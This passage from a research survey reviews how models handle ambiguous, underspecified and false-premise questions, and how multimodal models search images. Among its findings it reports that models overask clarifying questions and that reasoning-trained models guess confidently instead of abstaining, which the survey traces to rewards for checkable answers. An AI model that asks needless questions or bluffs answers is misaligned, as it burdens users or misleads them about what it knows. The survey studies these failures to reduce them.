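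The evidence that models "know" when a question is ambiguous is weaker than the title suggests. Most models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their success came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The judging prompt also mentioned that the question might be ambiguous, while the other prompt only requested an answer.

Newer models do the same. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to answer immediately if the prompt didn't mention ambiguity.

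### Listing the readings

The easiest remedy is to have the model list each possible reading with its answer, so the user can pick the right one. For the film request, it would return two labelled queries. Prompting alone doesn't achieve this reliably. When Saparina and Lapata told GPT-5.4 to look for up to five readings, it found all the valid answers to 8.4% of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions at low reasoning effort and 16.0% at high effort.

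They therefore trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning. The training program pairs the model's answers with the valid ones, using each answer at most once, and adds up how similar the pairs are. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if both queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on the type of question:

- Ambiguous question: total similarity ÷ number of valid answers
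- Clear question: total similarity ÷ number of answers the model gave

On the film request, the model scores 0.5 for giving one of the two valid answers and 1 for giving both, even if it adds a wrong third answer. On a clear question, a right answer with one unnecessary alternative scores 0.5. The training used three ambiguous questions for every clear one. Without that ratio, the model learned to give single answers and found all the valid answers on only 9.2% of ambiguous questions.

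| Model | Ambiguous questions with all valid answers found | Share of answers to clear questions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompt only | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompt only | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate correct lists | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 74.7% |

Both trained models had been trained on the same kinds of ambiguity, which gave them a large advantage over the prompted ones. On a different set of database questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning found all the valid answers 49.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the prompted Qwen3 235B, so its lead shrank from 56 points to 11. Listing several answers also burdens users who asked a clear question. A version trained on questions about text passages found all the valid answers to 61.0% of the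 ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were right.

A model can't list a reading it doesn't know about. *Tree of Clarifications* (2023) describes an early method that looks for readings in retrieved documents:

1. Retrieve more than 200 passages related to the question and keep the most relevant.
2. Have the model use them to write more specific versions of the question, such as "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?"
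3. Repeat the process on each new question, which produces a tree of readings, and prune the unhelpful ones.
4. Combine the remaining branches into one long answer.

The explicit instruction to write several versions matters, because Su and Cardie found that giving models passages alone made them less likely to ask what the user meant.

### Asking only when the answer matters

A clarifying question costs the user time, so it's worthwhile only if the reply is likely to improve what the model does next. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a program called REVOIR on this principle. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, weighs how well each fits the conversation, and simulates the user's replies to possible questions. REVOIR asks a question only if

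expected reward after the reply − cost of asking and replying > expected value of acting now

Suppose that, for the film request, a right result scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Asking then always scores 0.9, because the reply settles the meaning.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance that the budget applies to both genres | 0.70 | Ask |
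| 95% chance | 0.95 | Act |
| 70% chance, but both readings return the same films | 1.00 | Act |
| 70% chance, and the user can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.1 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 | Act |
| The same, but the request is to delete the films, and a wrong deletion costs 1 | 0.97 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.67 | Ask |

If both readings of a question return the same films, asking the user which one they meant is pointless, even though the model is still unsure. A rule that triggers a clarifying question whenever uncertainty is high would trigger one here too. In tests on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on reducing uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

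In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%. Language models simulated the users in these studies, and real people may give vaguer replies. REVOIR can also undervalue a question if the user's actual meaning isn't among the meanings it proposes.

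More reasoning did not remove the need for this calculation. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning levels above "low", and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that it used the extra tokens trying to improve its answer instead of considering whether to ask a question.

### The cost of asking too much

Dutta and colleagues tested a model that could ask questions freely. Their simulated user had a fixed meaning in mind, answered relevant questions and corrected wrong assumptions. The table shows averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA. Irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation, when the model knows little.

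| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 63.5% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 59.8% |
| Detailed rules based on earlier mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 64.7% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of conversations. In a typical failure, the user explained what "why" meant in the question, and the model kept splitting that meaning into finer variants and asking about each. It also asked the user to confirm things it had already understood.

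The detailed rules raised the share of conversations free of all three faults from 31.8% to 39.5%. Dutta and colleagues developed them partly from conversations on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The best policy also depends on the task. When users requested charts, the plain instruction to ask raised the share of faultless conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. It led to fewer repeated and irrelevant questions with chart requests than on AmbigQA. Dutta and colleagues attribute this difference largely to the data tables, which limited what a request could mean.

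### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered as written, whichever reading the model chooses. The right response may then be to *abstain*, or decline to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

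In a comparison of two reasoning models with the chat models they came from, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science. Giving one of the reasoning models more tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training reward is responsible. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Consistent with this, models in another family abstained less often after the training stage that rewards checkable answers.

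In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what models write when a problem lacks a fact needed to solve it. They define a missing premise as one whose removal leaves the question without exactly one valid answer. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 540 metres a week. Without "three times a week", the weekly total is unknown. The table shows results for 582 school maths problems, each with one number removed.

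| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote "alternatively" 16.9 times per response when a number was missing, compared with 1.7 times on complete problems. In 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete problems, it also questioned whether the problem was solvable, typically by the second step. Its reasoning therefore already included the correct alternative, that the problem was unsolvable, and generating more alternatives would not have helped. o1's result shows that a reasoning model can act on such doubts more often.

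However, doubts in a reasoning chain are not by themselves a reliable sign that a question has no answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted these doubts as abstentions, they also flagged more questions that did have an answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain worked better. It raised abstention in both chat and reasoning models with little loss of precision.

When a question is missing a fact, asking for it or giving a conditional answer can be more useful than refusing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a training method that favours these two responses. In James's case, the conditional answer is 180 metres times the number of sessions per week.

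False premises are harder to notice than missing numbers. "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" looks complete, but he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports tests of small open models on real Reddit questions, about a quarter of which contained a false premise. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of premise soundness averaged 0.93 for questions with true premises and 0.84 for those with false ones. With scores that close, a prompt telling the model to act on low ratings would do little.

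### What newer models do

Research from 2026 still links reasoning training to poor abstention on unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that seven reasoning models were worse than people at abstaining, and that their reasoning chains were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The paper traces both problems to reasoning training by comparing the models with their chat versions. It proposes rewarding efficient reasoning, so that a model stops once it has identified the missing information. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels in robot planning tasks.

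Some developers have clearly improved how their models handle nonsensical questions. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, describes a test of more than 80 models on 100 such questions from fields such as law and medicine. Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the premises far more often than models from other companies. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models released before the third quarter of 2025 accepted nonsense at least half the time, while the later Claude models pushed back more than 70% of the time. One of the three judges was a Claude model, which may have favoured Claude's style of reply.

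Models still miss many subtler errors. *RPCBench* (2026) tests 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests for recommendations that contain a flawed premise. The models detected the flaw 51.5% of the time on average, and the best model 60.0%. On 400 sound requests, they raised false alarms only 0.55% of the time, so they could probably question premises more often without raising many false alarms.

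A model may abstain often and still fail to abstain when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right option present and then with a wrong one in its place. With the right option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

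## Weighing several readings of an image

A picture can have more than one reading, just as a question can. Imagine a painting of tall ships in a row on a calm sea. The white sails look like stone piers and the cloud-edged gaps between them look like arches, so at first glance the painting shows a bridge. A user asks how many arches the bridge has. A model that weighs several readings would proceed like this:

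1. List the readings. The picture shows a bridge, or a row of ships that looks like one.
2. Name a visible detail that would tell them apart. Ships have hulls at the waterline, while piers go straight down into the water.
3. Look again at that detail, for example by enlarging the strip where the white shapes meet the sea.
4. Decide. If there are hulls, the model answers that the picture shows ships and no bridge.

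The third step is unusual because most multimodal models encode an image once and do not return to it while they reason, according to *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They can still attend to that encoding, but they can't recover details it lost. For example, an encoder that takes images 336 pixels wide shrinks a photograph 7,680 pixels wide by a factor of about 23, so an object 100 pixels wide ends up about four pixels wide.

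Most search methods for images automate only part of this procedure. They look for the telling detail or a useful series of questions or drawings, but don't list competing readings of the whole picture.

### Searching regions of the image

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ZoomEye*, treat an image as a tree. The whole image is the root, and each region splits into four quarters until the pieces are small enough for the encoder to take in without shrinking them. The model first names the object it needs to find, such as a dog. For each region, it then answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the dog is visible there, and whether zooming in further might reveal it. The program turns each answer into a score:

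score = 2 × P(yes) − 1

P(yes) is the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of "no", so a probability of 90% gives a score of 0.8 and 50% gives zero. A weighted sum of the two scores decides which region on the frontier to open next. The search can therefore leave an unpromising quarter of the image and zoom into another. It stops when the model is confident that it can answer the question from the current view.

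*DyFo* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search and adds a second model that specialises in locating objects. At each step, the search either narrows its view to something relevant to the question or widens it again. A region gets a reward only if its content matches the description of the target, and larger regions get larger rewards. The method then chooses an answer by a vote across the regions, weighted by their rewards.

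Both studies used V* Bench, which asks about small objects in 191 high-resolution images.

| Model | Search method | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DyFo | 48.7% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | ZoomEye | 48.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | DyFo | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | ZoomEye | 69.1% | 84.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | ZoomEye | 75.4% | 90.6% |

Neither study's main results include a comparison with a method that uses the same amount of computation, such as a vote over several answers. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain gains this large, because a vote can't restore details that the encoder lost.

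Zooming in can lower accuracy when the question depends on the whole scene. On satellite images, ZoomEye lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on questions about position from 61.4% to 48.5%. In the example Shen and colleagues examined, the search found the right object, but the model still gave the wrong position. They suggest the model has trouble relating a close-up to the full picture.

Li and colleagues also compared search orders on V* Bench. Monte Carlo tree search took an average of 3.2 steps to reach the highest-reward region, compared with 5.7 for breadth-first search and 6.2 for depth-first search. These step counts don't measure whether the model then answers correctly.

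### Searching over questions and drawings

*Socratic-MCTS* (Acuna, Lu and colleagues, 2025) searches over sub-questions instead of regions. For the painting, these might include "What is at the waterline?" and "What is behind the white shapes?" The model proposes up to six sub-questions at the first level and three at each later one. It answers each from the image without seeing the earlier reasoning, so that one mistake doesn't affect the next answer. The program scores a branch by having the model finish the reasoning eight times with different closing phrases and checking how much the answers agree.

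On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, this raised the accuracy of a 78-billion-parameter InternVL model from 51.7% for direct answers to 53.7%. With a single chain of thought, the model scored 50.6%. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 62.8% in subjects such as history, music and economics, but fell from 50.7% to 49.2% in the rest, which included science and engineering.

The method can require 320 short completions per question when it runs 40 rounds of search. Acuna and colleagues did not compare it with voting, which they acknowledge may be more practical. Like voting, scoring by agreement can favor a shared mistake. If all eight completions call the ships a bridge, that branch gets the top score.

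*VisuoThink* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model change the picture as it reasons. The model plans a step, runs code that adds a line to a diagram or moves a piece on a board, and looks at the result. In the full version, the model tries three candidates for each step, follows each to an outcome, and picks the most promising. The table shows accuracy on geometry problems (Geometry3K) and on puzzles about filling a rectangle with shapes.

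| Task and model | Chain-of-thought | Changing the picture, no search | Changing the picture, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, GPT-4o | 20.8% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| Geometry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Geometry, Qwen2-VL 72B | 18.8% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Tiling, GPT-4o | 0.8% | 19.3% | 51.2% |
| Tiling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Tiling, Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 20.2% |

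Search added about 15 points on average on tiling and 6 on geometry. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to feedback, since a simulated move on a board shows how close the model is to its goal, while a geometry attempt produces only a number. For Claude, though, search added little on tiling, and nearly all the improvement came from seeing the result of each move. On a second set of geometry problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates per step grew, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's errors in choosing among them.

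### Search compared with separate attempts

*Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared tree search with voting and best-of-N on ten datasets. GPT-4o-mini reasoned either in text alone or with *image steps*, in which it ran code to edit or draw on the picture. The table shows average accuracy on all ten datasets and on the three that ask general questions about images (V* Bench, MMVP and BLINK).

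| Method | All ten, text only | All ten, image steps | Image questions, text only | Image questions, image steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 56.7% | 68.8% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| Majority vote over five | 59.3% | 71.6% | 59.7% | 60.4% |
| Best of five | 61.4% | 73.7% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Beam search | 63.0% | 78.3% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.5% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 68.3% |

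With a single chain, image steps outperform text overall only because of three datasets about graphs. On the other seven datasets, image steps scored 62.1% and text scored 62.7%.

On the image questions, the best search over text did no better than best-of-five, while search over image steps beat best-of-five by about five points. Extra branches seem to have helped mainly when they gave the model a new view of the image. This fits the earlier finding that returning to the image can improve accuracy even within a single line of reasoning.

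The budgets were unequal, however. Beam search could generate 16 candidates per step, and the verifier judged each one five times, so a single step could involve up to 80 judgements, compared with 25 in total for best-of-five. Image steps also use more tokens than text steps. On a task about network capacity, they did worse than text under a tight token limit and better only under a looser one.

Lin and colleagues classified 100 wrong answers from each method that used image steps. Tree search reduced faulty intermediate steps, such as failed edits to the picture, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong answer. They attributed these errors mainly to a verifier that caught obvious mistakes but missed subtle ones.

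### How many hypotheses to consider

*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the procedure for the painting, because its model lists competing readings and compares them. The model has to name a person's emotions in a short video from their face, voice and words. Someone crying on a podium with a silver medal, for instance, may look sad but could also be proud or relieved.

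HyDRA is a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming the right emotions, comparing its hypotheses and citing evidence for them. They trained versions with different numbers of hypotheses. The scores, out of 100, combine the share of named emotions that are right with the share of right emotions that the model names.

| Hypotheses | Broad emotions | Fine distinctions | Average |
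|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reasoning) | 52.1 | 26.9 | 39.5 |
| One | 49.2 | 25.5 | 37.4 |
| Two | 55.5 | 30.5 | 43.0 |
| Three | 54.5 | 26.1 | 40.3 |
| Four | 53.5 | 26.3 | 39.9 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result with one hypothesis to confirmation bias. The model has to state a guess before checking the evidence, then uses the check to support that guess. With a second hypothesis, it can compare the two. The clips typically last only two to five seconds, so a third hypothesis often overlaps with the first two, and a fourth may lead the model to invent details.

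These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. The reward may also have disadvantaged the single-hypothesis version, because it requires a comparison even when there is nothing to compare. The researchers chose the length of training based on where evaluation scores peaked and used the same schedule for every version, which may have favoured the main, two-hypothesis version.

The method needed training to work. When Liu and colleagues only prompted the original model to propose, check and decide, its average score fell from 24.3 to 17.8. A larger model might follow such a prompt better, but they tested the method on only one small model.

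HyDRA also did well on clips in which face, voice and words conflicted, scoring 54.8 on broad emotions, compared with 55.5 on clips with less conflict. The original model's score hardly changed either (30.9 compared with 31.3), so HyDRA's advantage was about the same on both kinds of clip.

### A benchmark for width

In *Beyond Depth*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Think360 to test how well multimodal models explore alternatives. They searched competitions, textbooks, puzzle sites and earlier benchmarks, and selected 1,225 problems with images that require trying several possibilities. By default, they tested models on 740 of these. The table shows accuracy by the skill required, and a problem can require several skills. *Branch and bound* means exploring options while discarding those that cannot work.

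| Model | All | Perceiving and understanding | Trial and error | Divide and conquer | Branch and bound | Hypothesise and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 46.7% | 38.5% | 42.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| o3 | 42.3% | 43.3% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| MiMo-VL-RL 7B | 28.3% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 17.2% | 15.3% | 9.9% | 16.8% | 14.3% |

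All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores can't be used to judge current ones. The differences between skills may also reflect how hard each group's problems are.

For models that reveal their reasoning, GPT-4o arranges the steps in a tree and judges whether each is correct. Two scores follow:

- Depth is the share of correct steps on a path from the root to the deepest level, averaged over all such paths.
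- Width is the share of correct steps among those that follow directly from the same step, averaged over all steps with at least one successor.

The width score measures the average share of a step's successors that are correct, not the number of branches. A single chain of four correct steps gets 100%, because each step's only successor is correct. Another model might start from the same first step and try three continuations, two of which are wrong while the third leads through two more correct steps to the answer. The three steps with successors score 1/3, 1 and 1, so this model's width is 78%, lower than the single chain's even though it explored more.

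Chen and colleagues report that accuracy correlates more strongly with width (0.92) than with depth (0.85), and conclude that exploring in parallel matters more on these problems. But the width and depth scores both measure whether steps are correct, so the result may mostly show that models with fewer wrong steps reach more right answers.

Think360 also tests the search for solutions more than the reading of images. Chen and colleagues examined errors from two models and found that fewer than 8% were basic mistakes of perception or calculation. Replacing the image with a detailed written description usually made answers slightly more accurate.

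### Absent objects and misleading images

DyFo's tests included POPE, a hallucination benchmark in which a model must say whether a named object appears in an ordinary photograph. Half of the objects are absent. In the hardest version, the absent objects are things often found with something in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. DyFo raised accuracy by 0.4 to 8.1 points in all 18 combinations of model, photo collection and difficulty, and Li and colleagues conclude that it reduces hallucination.

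Their detailed figures don't support that conclusion. Half of the objects are absent, so the rate at which a model wrongly answers "yes" follows from its accuracy and the share of present objects it finds. The table shows this rate for Qwen2-VL on the hardest version.

| Photo collection | Method | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Without search | 81.9% | 10.6% |
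| COCO | DyFo | 87.1% | 13.5% |
| GQA | Without search | 58.2% | 6.4% |
| GQA | DyFo | 77.1% | 13.2% |

False "yes" answers became slightly more common in 17 of the 18 combinations and stayed level in the other. The models gained accuracy by finding more of the objects that were present. False "yes" answers may have increased because DyFo looks for the object named in the question and rewards regions that seem to match it. A search meant to make answers more truthful would also have to look for evidence that the object is absent.

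None of these studies tested its method on deliberately misleading images like those in TruthfulVQA, so breadth-first reasoning, the remedy Fang and colleagues propose, remains untested on them. Gains on small objects may not carry over to such images, because enlarging part of an illusion can remove the context that exposes it. For example, if someone in a photograph seems to hold the sun between two fingers, a close-up of the fingers makes the illusion stronger.

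To test directly whether considering several interpretations works better than considering one, an experiment would have to keep both the number of looks at the image and the length of the reasoning equal, since looking again can help by itself.
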